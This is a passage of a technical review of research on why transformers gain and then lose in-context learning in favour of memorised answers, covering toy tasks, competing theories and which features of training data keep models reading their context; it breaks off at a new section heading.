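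The researchers thought ICL was held back because an induction circuit has to match two different drawings of the same character, while CIWL matches a drawing to a label that never varies. So they changed the data to make the matching image in the context identical to the query. Each character still had 20 drawings across the dataset, so memorising the labels was as hard as before.

In-context learning now persisted. The flip score rose to 100% and stayed there, even though every label was still fixed and the network could have memorised them all.

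They repeated the experiment in the 12-layer setup from 2023, making all three matching images identical to the query. ICL again showed no sign of declining. This result is less conclusive, because fading takes much longer in the larger network and the comparison run had not completely lost ICL by the end. Still, a small change in the data had the predicted effect in both networks, which supports the account better than the toy model's fit to the original curves does.

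### Three directions for context and one for memory

*Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (Musat, Pimentel and colleagues, July 2026) separates the two kinds of learning more cleanly, using mathematical analysis in a simpler setting. It studies tasks in which a network has to find relevant groups of tokens in its context. It proves that, under certain assumptions, training moves an attention-only network along a small number of directions. Each direction is a particular way of changing many weights together, and has a simple meaning.

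For a two-layer network with one head per layer, there are 28 such directions. The researchers trained it on pairs of tokens, where it sees the first token of a pair and has to predict the second. Some tokens were common and had a usual partner that the network could memorise. Others were rare, and only the context showed what followed them. Just four directions grew appreciably:

- The first-layer head attends to the previous token.
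- The second-layer head matches the current token against what the first head copied.
- The output reads the token that the second head retrieved.
- The output maps the current token straight to its memorised partner.

The first three form an induction circuit, and the fourth is purely in-weights learning (IWL). To confirm this, the researchers removed everything from the trained network except selected directions.

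| Directions kept | ICL accuracy | IWL accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 77% | 22% |
| The three for ICL | 75% | 10% |
| The one for IWL | 1% | 99% |

Removing any one of the three ICL directions reduced ICL accuracy to 5% or less. An induction circuit barely works when a part is missing, which fits the long delay that Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues saw on ICL-only data.

In the IWL column, the whole network scored only 22% on the memory test, while the memory direction alone scored 99%. The network had stored the associations almost perfectly, but its other parts seem to have overridden them. So a model that fails a memory test may still have memorised the answers.

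The competition also works differently here. In this network IWL develops first, because one direction is enough for it. Once IWL gets a query right, that query contributes almost nothing to the loss, so it no longer provides a signal for building the induction circuit. According to Musat and colleagues, the training signal for ICL shrinks to a fraction

f_r + (1 − f_r) f_v

where f_r is the share of queries with rare tokens, and f_v is how often a common token is followed by something other than its usual partner. If both are 10%, ICL receives 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 19%, of the signal it would otherwise get.

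This explains why memorisation can delay ICL, but not why ICL would disappear after it has formed. The order probably differs because the networks had to memorise different amounts. Musat and colleagues used 16 common tokens, while the other study used 12,800 characters. Their theorem also relies on a simplified network, in which the token vectors are fixed and don't overlap.

A three-layer network can form an induction circuit from any two of its layers, which gives three possible circuits. The two that shared a component in the first layer appeared to help each other, while the third competed with both.

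### A related task where the other layer changes

The switch doesn't always happen in the first layer. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained two-layer transformers with feed-forward parts on the Markov-chain task that Park and colleagues had used. When there were roughly 94 to 7,000 training chains, the networks first learned to estimate an unfamiliar chain's probabilities from the context, using a form of induction circuit. With enough further training, they switched to recalling the chains they had memorised.

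Here the first layer attended to the previous state both before and after the switch. The second layer at first found earlier occurrences of the current state and read off what had followed them. After the switch, it averaged information from the whole context into one vector that identified the chain. The last feed-forward part then used that vector to retrieve the chain's probabilities.

Gibson and colleagues tested this by taking the vector the network formed while reading chain B and inserting it while the network read chain A. The network then predicted using B's probabilities.

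In both studies, the network still needs the context after the switch, as it did in He and colleagues' arithmetic task. Under CIWL, the context limits which labels are available, and in the Markov-chain task it shows which chain to recall.

### What someone testing a prompt would see

Suppose a company trains a model to sort customer emails, always with a prompt that assigns refund requests to folder A and complaints to folder B, and the model ends up with something like CIWL. If a tester deletes the prompt, the model fails because it no longer has the folder names to choose from. Accuracy recovers when the tester restores the prompt, which looks like good evidence that the model is following it.

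Then the company swaps the folders, so that refund requests should go to B. The model still puts them in A. It uses the prompt to identify which folders exist, but not to decide what goes in each one. This is a loss of steering, as with the French-speaking chatbot, but here deleting the prompt would wrongly suggest that steering still works, and only a flip test would expose the problem.

Nobody has shown that a deployed chatbot works this way, but some language models have behaved similarly. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022) reports that replacing the labels in a prompt's worked examples with random ones barely reduced performance on a range of classification and multiple-choice tasks. Performance still depended on which set of labels the prompt used, the kind of text in the examples, and the overall format. A CIWL network would behave like this, but so would any model that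 already knew the task and needed the examples only to recognise it.

Flipped labels are a better test than random ones because they contain a consistent rule to follow. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) tested them on eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. Given eight examples with "positive" and "negative" swapped, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 Instruct model followed the swap in 52.6% of answers on one set of film reviews and 51.6% on another. When sorting news by topic, it followed the changed labels 20.8% of the time.

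Krishna Kumar concludes that such models cannot learn flipped labels from a prompt, and reports a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero. But an answer counts toward this rate only if it matches both the true label and the flipped one, which is impossible when the two differ. The figures near 50% are more informative, but they could mean either that the model followed the examples half the time or that the conflict made it guess. The prompt also kept its usual instruction to classify each review's sentiment, so the examples conflicted with the instruction as well as with the weights.

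Other small models have done better. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) tested models that replace some or all of their attention layers with a different mechanism, and swapped labels such as "hate" and "non-hate" in the examples. On tasks that required understanding a text in the prompt, all the models, including two with just over a billion parameters, learned the swapped labels.

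These studies test language models only after training, so they can show that a model gives too little weight to what its prompt assigns, but not that it followed such assignments earlier in training and later stopped.

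## Why training comes to prefer the memorised answer

Training lowers the loss, so we would expect a network to end up with memorised answers when those are more accurate, as they are in the regression and Markov-chain tasks. It is harder to explain why the network first learns a less accurate method that also works on new tasks, and why it then loses that method. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* attributes this to circuits that share parts and compete, but its toy model assumes that memorisation has the long-run advantage. Other, more general explanations differ on whether competing circuits are involved. They are easiest to compare in linear regression, where exact formulas exist for both the best memorising method and the best general one.

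### Two ways to read the same context

*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) used the same kind of regression task as Panwar and colleagues, in which the network has to infer a hidden list of eight numbers, w, from up to 16 inputs x and their outputs y (w · x plus noise). Before training, the researchers drew M tasks from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve), and every training sequence used one of them.

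The memorising predictor knows all M training tasks. It estimates the current task as a weighted average of them:

ŵ = Σᵢ pᵢ wᵢ, with pᵢ proportional to exp(−Σⱼ (yⱼ − wᵢ · xⱼ)² / 2σ²)

Here σ² is the variance of the noise, and the shares pᵢ add up to one. A training task gets a large share if it fits the examples in the context well. No other method has a lower average error on the training tasks.

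The generalising predictor is ridge regression, which fits a line to the context and pulls the estimate slightly towards zero to allow for noise:

ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy

X contains the inputs, one per row, y contains the outputs, and I is the identity matrix. This formula doesn't use the training tasks. It has the lowest average error on new tasks drawn from the same bell curve.

A one-dimensional example shows the difference. Here, a task is the slope of a line through the origin. Suppose there are two training tasks, with slopes +1 and −1, and the noise variance is 0.25. The context comes from an unfamiliar task with slope 0.4 and contains two points, both at x = 1 with y = 0.4.

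A slope of +1 misses each point by 0.6. The squared errors add up to 0.72, and dividing by 2σ² = 0.5 gives 1.44, so this task gets a weight of exp(−1.44), or 0.237. A slope of −1 misses each point by 1.4 and gets a weight of exp(−7.84), or 0.0004. The first task therefore has about 99.8% of the total weight, and the memoriser's estimate is 0.997. Ridge regression gives 0.8 / (2 + 0.25), or 0.356, which is much closer to the true slope.

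| Context, all points at x = 1 | True slope | Memoriser | Generaliser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two points with y = 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.997 | 0.356 |
| Sixteen points with y = 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.000 | 0.394 |
| Two points with y = 1 | 1 | 1.000 | 0.889 |

The memoriser treats an unfamiliar task as the nearest familiar one. More examples don't help, because they only increase the probability it assigns to a slope of +1. But when the context comes from a familiar task, as in the last row, the memoriser is almost exactly right and the generaliser falls short. Training contains only familiar tasks, so the loss always favours the memoriser.

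### More training does not always mean more memorising

Raventós and colleagues nevertheless found networks that behaved like the generaliser. Their eight-layer transformer matched the memoriser when trained on up to about 64 tasks. With more training tasks, it did better on new tasks than the memoriser would have, though it could have reached a lower training loss.

With fewer than about 16,000 tasks, training the networks on more sequences from the same tasks made them memorise more, as one would expect. The effect reversed somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, and extra training then brought the networks closer to ridge regression.

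Training for longer didn't move the threshold in a smaller network, where it lay between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks. This network was trained for two million steps, four times as long as before, to test whether the earlier networks had simply needed more time to start memorising. With up to 1,024 tasks, it approached ridge regression and then moved away, and each doubling of the number of tasks delayed the turning point by about 39%. With more tasks, this pattern no longer held, and the network was still approaching ridge regression when training ended. Above the threshold, its learning curve looked much like that of a network with an unlimited supply of tasks.

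Raventós and colleagues also tested whether the networks had memorised the tasks too imprecisely to tell them apart. They built a version of the memoriser that replaced each training task with a range of similar tasks. They chose the width of that range to work as well as possible on new tasks, but the transformer still did better.

A good theory therefore has to explain why the general method appears, why it often fades, and why it seems to last when there are enough tasks.

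### Generalising as a stage on the way to memorising

Turnbull and Simon note that neural networks tend to learn simple functions before complicated ones. They argue that ridge regression is approximately the simple part of the memorising predictor, so a network learning to memorise will pass close to ridge regression on the way.

The one-dimensional example shows why this is plausible. Multiply each x in the context by its y and call the total S. With training slopes of +1 and −1, the memoriser's formula simplifies to

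ŵ = tanh(S / σ²)

The function tanh is almost straight near zero and flattens out at +1 and −1. Ridge regression divides the same quantity S by a number that depends only on the inputs, so its estimate plotted against S is a straight line. A network that has learned only the straight part of tanh will behave roughly like ridge regression. As it learns the curved parts, its estimates move towards +1 or −1, and it gets worse at estimating slopes in between.

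Turnbull and Simon worked this out in detail for kernel regression, where the theory predicts the order in which it learns the parts of a function. It first learns the average of the training tasks. It then learns a term that multiplies the new input by an x and a y from the context, which gives approximately ridge regression. It learns higher-order terms last, and these depend on finer statistics of the training tasks.

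A bell curve is fully described by its mean and its covariance (how much the values spread and vary together), so it contributes nothing to the higher-order terms. Those terms come from chance features of the collection of tasks, which never matches the bell curve exactly. According to this account, a network that is good at new tasks has underfitted its training data, and it gets worse at them as it learns the quirks of the collection.

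Kernel regression has no adjustable internal parts that could form a circuit, but it needs too much memory to reach the final stage in practice. The researchers therefore trained a two-layer network, with its first layer frozen at random values, on more than three billion sequences. Its error on new tasks fell, then rose again after about 10 million sequences as it learned the higher-order terms. This shows that a network doesn't need competing circuits to gain and then lose the ability to handle new tasks.

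The theory also predicts that a small collection of training tasks, if well chosen, should keep a network from memorising. If memorising depends on how far the tasks depart from a bell curve, their number matters only indirectly, because a larger random collection usually resembles the bell curve more closely. Turnbull and Simon picked four tasks in three dimensions, with an average of zero and the same spread in every direction. The partly frozen network learned to handle new tasks almost perfectly and hadn't started memorising after a billion sequences.

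They then tested 12-layer transformers, which can form circuits. Each network trained on 256 tasks with the same mean and covariance, but the collections differed in kurtosis, a measure of how heavy a distribution's tails are. With an ordinary random collection, the network approached ridge regression and then began to memorise. When the researchers reduced the excess kurtosis to 30% of its usual value, memorising began later. When they removed the excess entirely, the network kept generalising for the whole run.

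This is strong evidence that the number of tasks isn't what matters most, at least in regression. But the theory doesn't yet fully explain transformers. The simple term recovers only a fraction L / (L + d + 1) of the true task, where L is the number of examples and d is the number of dimensions. With 16 examples in eight dimensions, that is 64%, while Raventós and colleagues' transformers came close to full ridge regression. Turnbull and Simon suspect that transformers learn a helpful correction earlier than kernel methods do. They also haven't shown that the theory extends beyond linear regression with Gaussian inputs.

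### Choosing a method for each item

*Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* approaches the problem through labelling tasks, where some items are common and others rare. Its theoretical model contains two predictors and a gate:

prediction = α × (answer from the weights) + (1 − α) × (answer from the context)

The predictor that uses the weights stores a separate answer for every item. The predictor that uses the context averages the labels there, counting items more heavily if they resemble the query. The gate α, which lies between 0 and 1, can differ from one input to another, and over time it shifts to whichever predictor has had the lower total loss on that input. Since the model predicts each example before learning from it, these past losses are a reasonable guide to how well each predictor will do on new data.

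The context predictor can't become perfect in this model, because irrelevant labels always get some of the weight. The stored answers keep improving. If there are C possible labels and the model has seen an item n times, the avoidable part of the loss is roughly

(C − 1)/2 × log(n)/n

With ten labels, this is about 1.04 after ten examples and 0.03 after a thousand. In-context learning (ICL) therefore has the advantage while an item is new, and in-weights learning (IWL) has it once the model has trained on the item often enough. Common items reach that point much earlier in training than rare ones.

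The main prediction held in small transformers trained on artificial data. In-context learning (ICL) faded sooner for common classes than for rare ones, so for a while the same network used its weights for common classes and its context for rare ones. With 95 rare classes instead of five, ICL lasted longer. Strong noise in the items, which makes them hard to memorise, stopped ICL from fading.

However, noise didn't have this effect on Omniglot. With very noisy images, a network that could only use its weights never did better than one trained to use the context, yet the ordinary transformer still lost in-context learning as the amount of data grew. According to the model, the gate should have kept favouring the context here, so the model must be incomplete.

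It also leaves open what happens when both methods can solve the task perfectly, as in Singh and colleagues' original experiment. When the researchers trained on two such cases for millions of steps, ICL persisted on the artificial data but partly declined on Omniglot. They suggest that the context method may be slightly worse on Omniglot because attention spreads over irrelevant images. That would fit the finding in *Strategy Coopetition* that ICL persists when the matching image is identical to the query, and so easier to find.

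### A race between two parts of the network

In *Differential Learning Kinetics Govern the Transition from Memorization to Generalization*, Nguyen and Reddy (2024) tested whether networks learn to use their context when they run out of room to memorise. They used a small transformer with one attention layer and a feed-forward part. The network saw 100 items, each with one of two labels, and had to label a copy of one of them. When the training data contained far fewer than about 10,000 different items, the network memorised the labels and never developed in-context learning. When the data contained far more, it learned to copy the label from the context.

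The feed-forward part had enough room to memorise the answers. In separate experiments, it could memorise up to 50,000 items, but it needed longer to do so than the attention layer needed to learn copying.

Nguyen and Reddy explain the switch with a simplified network in which the two parts work independently and add their outputs:

z = z_attention + z_memory

The network turns z into a probability for one of the two labels. As in Musat and colleagues' network, when one part gets the label right, the other has less training signal. If memorisation finishes first, the attention layer has no signal left to learn from, and ICL never forms. If ICL forms first, the loss becomes so small that memorisation becomes very slow.

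The outcome then depends on how fast the model learns to copy and how fast it memorises. Learning to copy takes time proportional to N, the number of items in the context, while memorising K items takes time proportional to about K^0.7. Setting these times equal gives a predicted threshold for ICL that grows as N^1.43. The measured threshold in the original transformer grew as N^1.41.

The simplified network also predicts that chance differences in the starting weights should matter a lot near the threshold. In about 250 runs near this threshold, the networks either acquired ICL fairly early or never did. Ku and colleagues likewise found that the relative difficulty of acquiring the two strategies determines how a network moves between them.

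The explanation of why ICL fades is less convincing. Slow memorisation alone doesn't remove it, because the network could keep both methods. In Nguyen and Reddy's account, a penalty on the attention weights (L2 regularisation) does the rest. After ICL has formed, the loss is approximately

c × exp(−w) + λw²/2

where w is the strength of the attention layer's contribution, λ is the size of the penalty, and c is the error that memory would leave on its own. As memorisation improves, c shrinks. A strong attention contribution then brings little benefit but still carries the penalty, so training reduces w towards zero. Without the penalty, w keeps growing and ICL remains.

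In Nguyen and Reddy's experiments, ICL faded only when they penalised the attention layer more heavily than the feed-forward part. But in the Omniglot experiments, a penalty on large weights seemed to prevent ICL from fading. Nguyen and Reddy suggest that the effects of a single penalty on the whole network are hard to separate because it acts on both methods at once. They may be right, but this means their theory predicts when ICL appears much better than whether it lasts.

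### A trade-off between fit and simplicity

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) analyses what a sensible learner would do rather than what happens inside the network. It treats the memoriser and the generaliser as rival hypotheses about the training data. The memoriser fits the data better, but it is more complex because it has to contain every training task. A learner that prefers simplicity should therefore start with the generaliser and switch to the memoriser only as evidence builds up.

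They express the balance as

η = γ N^(1−α) ΔL − ΔK

N is the number of training steps, ΔL is how much lower the memoriser's loss is, and ΔK is the penalty for its extra complexity. The constants γ and α describe how quickly evidence accumulates, and the constant β is used to calculate ΔK. The generaliser dominates when η is negative, and the memoriser dominates when it is positive. When η is near zero, the network's predictions should be a weighted average of the two. The researchers estimated each predictor's complexity by compressing the code and data it needs with standard programs and measuring the resulting size.

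They fitted the three constants to transformers trained on regression, labelling, and guessing the mix of coloured balls in an urn. The fit was very good. In regression, for example, the formula accounted for about 97% of the variation in the networks' predictions, including under training conditions the researchers hadn't used to fit the constants.

The switch to memorising happens when η is zero, which gives

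N* = (ΔK / γΔL)^(1/(1−α))

More tasks make the memoriser more complex and also reduce its advantage, because a large collection resembles the distribution it came from. Both changes delay the switch. If α were 0.5, doubling the ratio of ΔK to ΔL would make the switch take four times as long. In the urn task, the time to the switch grew faster than the number of tasks, and with the most tasks the switch came even later than predicted. The researchers had gradually reduced the size of the training steps, which kept the networks closer to the formula, and they think this effect wore off as training went on.

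Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, reached a similar explanation using a different measure of complexity, taken from the network itself. They changed the weights slightly and recorded how much the loss rose, which indicates how many parameters a solution effectively depends on. In two-layer transformers, the complexity of the memorising solution increased with the number of tasks and overtook that of ridge regression at about the point where fading began. This is useful support because the measure wasn't fitted to the networks' predictions. But the measured complexity unexpectedly levelled off above 32 tasks, perhaps because the networks hadn't memorised the tasks completely.

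Neither version depends on how the network carries out each method, so the account applies widely. For the same reason, a good fit can't show whether two circuits compete or one function gradually changes.

### Competing circuits or successive approximation

Most of the theories involve some form of competition. Park and colleagues describe their Markov-chain results as a competition between algorithms, and Nguyen and Reddy assign the two methods to different parts of the network. Turnbull and Simon instead describe a single function that becomes more detailed. On their view, the network keeps improving its approximation of the memoriser, without ever switching to a rival method, and this happens to make it worse on new tasks.

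Their frozen and kernel models prove that the rise and fall can happen without circuits, but not that it happens this way in transformers. Direct interventions suggest that circuits matter there. Gibson and colleagues, who found separate circuits for memorising and generalising in the Markov-chain task, slowed the learning of one component of the induction circuit without changing what the network could compute. The network then needed about twice as many training chains to develop that circuit. In another experiment, they made memorising easier by giving the last feed-forward part the identity of the current chain, and the number of chains needed rose about tenfold. A race between two circuits predicts both results. If generalising were only a stage on the way to memorising, faster memorisation should shorten that stage, but there would be no obvious reason for the network to skip it.

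The Omniglot experiments support the same conclusion. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues blocked the induction circuit and showed that a network can reach context-constrained in-weights learning (CIWL) without passing through in-context learning (ICL). Ridge regression could plausibly be a rough version of the regression memoriser, since both calculate a slope from the same examples. But the Omniglot labels are arbitrary, so it's much harder to see how copying one from the context could be a rough version of remembering that character X is 24.

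The kurtosis experiment is the best evidence on the other side. With kurtosis removed, the transformers began memorising much later or not at all, even though the number of tasks stayed at 256 and the memoriser's potential accuracy changed only slightly. A theory based only on the number of tasks wouldn't explain this. The circuit theories could explain it if removing kurtosis makes the memorising circuit slower to learn, but they didn't predict it.

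The two views may also overlap. Gibson and colleagues built a simplified network that contained the memorising circuit but couldn't form an induction circuit. When trained on few chains, it memorised them. With enough chains and a long enough internal vector, it learned to estimate the probabilities of unfamiliar chains as well as an induction circuit would. The same circuit can therefore memorise or generalise depending on the data. Successive approximation seems to describe regression well, and competition seems to describe the labelling and Markov-chain tasks better. Nobody has run the decisive comparison, which would change the higher-order statistics of the training tasks and track the separate circuits in the same network.

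### Many tasks, and tasks that never repeat

According to Turnbull and Simon, a kernel method with enough data will eventually memorise any large but limited collection of tasks. The trade-off theories imply something similar, because even a tiny advantage in loss adds up over time. But Carroll and colleagues' networks stayed with ridge regression when they had 362 or more training tasks, as Raventós and colleagues' networks did above their threshold. Carroll and colleagues leave the question open, but mention limited capacity and too little training as possible reasons. In the urn task, however, Wurgaft and colleagues saw even networks with many tasks drift slowly towards the memoriser.

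Gibson and colleagues offer a way to reconcile these results. In their Markov-chain task, the network generalises and then gradually stops only when there are between about 94 and 7,000 chains. The lower limit depends on learning speed, because above it the induction circuit starts to form before the network can memorise the chains. Above the upper limit, which depends on capacity, the network can't store and retrieve the chains well enough to benefit from memorising them, so generalising should last indefinitely.

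The upper limit is an extrapolation, because training runs are finite. The measured time that the network generalised before it began to memorise grew roughly as 1/(7,000 − K)², where K is the number of chains, which implies a limit of about 7,000 chains. A separate estimate, based on the share of chains that the network memorised, put the limit at about 5,000.

If capacity sets the limit, the limit will be higher in larger models. In the stripped-down network, removing one hidden layer from the last feed-forward part lowered it about tenfold. Wurgaft and colleagues found more memorising in networks with wider feed-forward parts. Raventós and colleagues' threshold rose when they made their small network wider or deeper, although widening the larger one made no difference. Tasks varied enough to protect ICL in a small model may therefore not be varied enough for a large one.

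When no task ever repeats, all four theories predict that ICL should last, though for different reasons:

- In the gated model, each item appears only once, so the stored answers never become reliable enough to take over.
- In Nguyen and Reddy's model, memory can't reduce the loss, so the attention layer never loses its training signal. They also tested this by replacing all the items at every training step, and used these runs to confirm that the time needed to learn ICL grows in proportion to the length of the context.
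- In Wurgaft and colleagues' formula, the memoriser's complexity keeps growing while its advantage shrinks to nothing, so the time to the switch becomes infinite.
- In Turnbull and Simon's account, an endless supply of tasks from a bell curve has no accidental quirks to learn, and the memoriser and the generaliser become the same.

However, a network that never sees the same task twice can still learn which kinds of task are common. Raventós and colleagues trained some networks on tasks from a different distribution, the Laplace, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails. With enough tasks, these networks learned the best method for that distribution instead of ordinary ridge regression.

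This is usually desirable, but it can produce the same failure as memorising. Suppose every training slope is new, but all are very close to +1 or −1. The best method for that data will still estimate a slope of 0.4 as roughly 1. Similarly, if a company trains its chatbot on thousands of differently worded system prompts that all ask for the same few behaviours, the model may learn to treat an unusual instruction as the nearest usual one.

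## Which training data keep a model reading its context

A model should keep using in-context learning (ICL) if no task ever repeats, and come to rely on memorised answers if the same few tasks keep coming back. Most training data fall between these extremes. A new colleague's surname may appear in a single email, while the capital of France appears in thousands of documents. Chan and colleagues varied features of the data one at a time in the Omniglot labelling task to find out which ones matter. Singh and colleagues repeated several of these experiments with much longer training to see whether ICL lasted once it had appeared.

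### Items that come in clusters

Burstiness is the tendency of an item to occur in clusters instead of evenly across the data. Names are bursty. Most documents never mention Petra Lindqvist, but one that does will probably mention her several times.

In Chan and colleagues' experiments, bursty sequences showed the query's character three times, and the other sequences showed randomly chosen characters, which almost never included it. Raising the share of bursty sequences strengthened ICL and weakened in-weights learning (IWL). One would expect this, because the share also determines how often the context is useful.

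Burstiness made the later decline gentler too, but ICL faded even in Singh and colleagues' main experiment, where every sequence was bursty.

Clustering may also help by bringing matching items closer together. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) found that induction circuits form more slowly when the context is longer, and suggested that burstiness effectively shortens the context.

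### More characters and more drawings

Increasing the number of characters from 100 to 1,600, and then to 12,800, strengthened ICL and weakened IWL. This is partly because each character comes up less often, so the network has fewer chances to memorise its label. But even when Chan and colleagues compared networks that had seen each character equally often, the one with 1,600 characters memorised them much more slowly. In Singh and colleagues' longer runs, ICL peaked higher and declined more slowly with 12,800 characters than with 1,600.

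Variation among images of the same character has a less consistent effect. Chan and colleagues compared networks that always saw the same image of a character, networks that saw it with random noise, and networks that saw 20 people's drawings of it. To their surprise, more variation generally led to more in-context learning. It made both in-context learning and memorisation harder, but it hurt memorisation more.

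In the longer runs, going from 10 drawings per character to 20 raised ICL's peak but made its decline steeper. Singh and colleagues then compared two ways of dividing 256,000 images. ICL peaked higher and faded more slowly with 12,800 characters and 20 drawings of each than with 1,600 characters and 160 of each. Beyond some point, more drawings per character seemed to harm ICL.

One likely reason is that variation also makes it harder to match the query to its counterpart in the context. In support of this, in-context learning persisted when the two images were identical.

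Chan and colleagues also gave each character several possible labels and picked one for each sequence. Memorizing a character's labels could then narrow down the answer but not determine it, and the more labels a character had, the stronger ICL became. Many words, such as "bank", likewise have more than one meaning but usually keep the same one throughout a document.

Data that produce ICL in a transformer don't always produce it in other kinds of network. Chan and colleagues trained two older designs, a plain recurrent network and an LSTM, on such data, and neither ever did better than guessing on the ICL test.

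### Common and rare items

In the experiments so far, every character was equally common. Words are not. Their frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, in which the item of rank r appears with a probability proportional to

1 / r^α

The exponent α sets how unequal the frequencies are. When α is 0, all items are equally common, and in natural languages α is about 1. Chan and colleagues applied this formula to 12,800 characters, which gives the following frequencies.

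| Exponent | Share of the ten most common characters | Frequency of the rarest character |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.08% | 1 in 12,800 |
| 1 | 29% | About 1 in 128,000 |
| 2 | 94% | About 1 in 270 million |

With an exponent of 0, the network learned to use its context and memorised almost nothing. As the exponent rose, in-context learning weakened and the network got better at remembering the ten most common characters, though it never memorised the rare ones. At an exponent of 1, it was good at both memorising the common characters and learning new ones from context.

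One weakness of this result is that the ICL test compares only the two labels in the context. Networks trained with an exponent of 1 could still use the context to choose between those two. But when Chan and colleagues let the networks choose from all their labels, these did noticeably worse, because they more often answered with a label that wasn't in the context.

Singh and colleagues trained for longer with exponents of 0, 1 and 2. With an exponent of 1, in-context learning peaked much later and then declined slowly. With an exponent of 2 it never appeared, since memorising is enough when a handful of characters make up nearly all the data.

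### Why ordinary text should delay the decline

Natural language has a large vocabulary with a long tail of rare words, and Musat and colleagues note that documents tend to mention a concept either several times or not at all.

The frequencies above show how rare items delay the decline. With an exponent of 1, about nine in ten characters appear less often than they would if all were equally common, and the rarest appears a tenth as often. If a network needs a certain number of encounters to memorise a label, it will take ten times as long to memorise the rarest one. Until then, the network still benefits from using the context.

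But this only postpones the decline, because the list of characters is fixed and their labels never change. Every character eventually appears often enough for the model to memorise its label, and more characters or a longer tail would only delay this further. Ordinary text keeps introducing new people, places and events, though a company's fine-tuning data may not.

Some direct evidence comes from real text, though it concerns how ICL forms, not how long it lasts. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained small language models on a billion tokens of web text and varied how many passages contained a repeated pair of tokens, such as "Petra Lindqvist" appearing twice. More repetition produced stronger induction heads, which are the second-layer heads of induction circuits. None formed when only 30% of passages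 contained repeats.

The repeats also have to be consistent. If "Petra" is followed by "Lindqvist" once and by "said" the next time, copying gives the wrong answer. In further experiments on more artificial data, Aoyama and colleagues found that whether induction heads form depends largely on how often pairs of tokens repeat and how reliably the first token predicts the second.

They also found a formula for when the heads form in ordinary text. The number of training tokens needed is proportional to

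B^0.63 × C^0.38

where B is the number of passages in each training step and C is the length of a passage. Doubling the length therefore delays induction heads by about 30% in tokens. The size of the model made no significant difference. Very short passages prevented the heads altogether: with 16 tokens or fewer, there were too few repeats to learn from.

### Stable tasks and reliable prompts

Ku and colleagues trace many of these effects to two properties of the training data. Environmental stability is how consistent the right answer is from one prompt to the next during training. Cue reliability is how well a single prompt indicates the right answer. They expected models to rely on their weights when the task is stable, and on the context when the task changes and prompts are reliable.

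They tested this on two tasks. In the sinusoid task, the network sees ten points from a wave, y = A sin(x + φ), and predicts the height of the wave at another x. Adding random noise to the ten heights makes the prompt less reliable. To control stability, the researchers updated the height A and the shift φ at every training step:

new values = α × old values + (1 − α) × random values

With α at 0, every step has an unrelated wave. With α at 1, the wave never changes.

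In the Omniglot task, each of the 1,623 characters has a label of 0 or 1. The prompt shows two labelled images, one of which has the same character as the query. Each label in the prompt is correct with probability ρ, so the labels are uninformative at ρ = 0.5 and always correct at ρ = 1. After each training step, every character keeps its label with probability γ, and label stability is defined as α = 2γ − 1. At α = 0.9, 5% of the labels flip at each step.

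They used flip tests to see which source a network followed. They measured the error of its answer twice, against the answer the prompt implied (E_ICL) and against the one training implied (E_IWL), and combined the two:

S = E_IWL / (E_ICL + E_IWL)

Suppose the prompt implies a height of −0.4, training implies 0.8, and the network answers −0.3. The squared error is 0.01 against the prompt's value and 1.21 against the training value, so S is 0.99 and the network is following the prompt almost completely. An answer of 0.2, halfway between the two values, would give an S of 0.5.

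Ku and colleagues trained four-layer transformers for 50,000 steps on 132 combinations of stability and reliability for each task, with three random starts for each. The results largely matched their expectation. In the sinusoid task, S fell steeply as the wave became more stable. In Omniglot, most of the change occurred near the stable end. Below α = 0.95, the reliability of the prompt mattered most, and the network followed its context if the prompt was usually right.

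### Where the simple rule breaks down

Stability alone doesn't determine whether a network ends up memorising answers. On a perfectly stable Omniglot task, networks did so when the prompt was sometimes wrong, because memory could then beat copying. But when the prompt was always right, they still strongly preferred the context at the end of training. Ku and colleagues suggest that keeping ICL may take a transformer almost no effort, or that memorising 1,623 labels may take too much when copying already works.

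This seems to contradict the findings of Singh and colleagues, whose prompts were also always right and whose labels never changed. Training length may explain the difference. Ku and colleagues trained their networks on 6.4 million sequences, while in Singh and colleagues' main experiment ICL was still rising after 16 million. Ku and colleagues' result therefore shows that reliable prompts can keep ICL dominant for a while, but not that they keep it dominant permanently.

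Whether networks relied first on the context or on their weights also varied. In the stable Omniglot task, they relied on the context at first and gradually shifted to their weights, as in the original experiments. In the sinusoid task with α = 0.8, they started with their weights and learned to use the context later, particularly when it contained little noise.

Ku and colleagues explain the order by how hard each strategy is to learn. In Omniglot, copying a label is easy for attention, while memorising 1,623 labels takes many examples. In the sinusoid task, a network can quickly learn one typical wave but needs a more complicated mechanism to fit a new one from ten points. To measure this difficulty, they trained networks on data that strongly favoured one strategy and added up the training loss over the whole run, which gives a smaller total for a strategy that is learned quickly. As expected,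 ICL had the smaller total in Omniglot and IWL in the sinusoid task.

In the sinusoid task, the updating formula also makes the waves more alike. Blending old and new values pulls them towards the middle of the range, and at α = 0.8 the spread of A and φ settles at a third of what it is at α = 0. A network can then do fairly well by always predicting the average wave, so low variety may explain part of the apparent effect of stability.

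The best test of the explanation was to make memorising easier by cutting the number of characters from 1,623 to 100. With α at 0.999 and a prompt that was right 95% of the time, the network trained on 1,623 characters relied mainly on the context throughout. With 100 characters, it relied on its weights at first, with S below 0.2, and only later switched to the context. Each label flips about once every 2,000 steps at this α, so memorised labels keep going out of date, which may be why the network eventually switched.

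### The comparison with genetic assimilation

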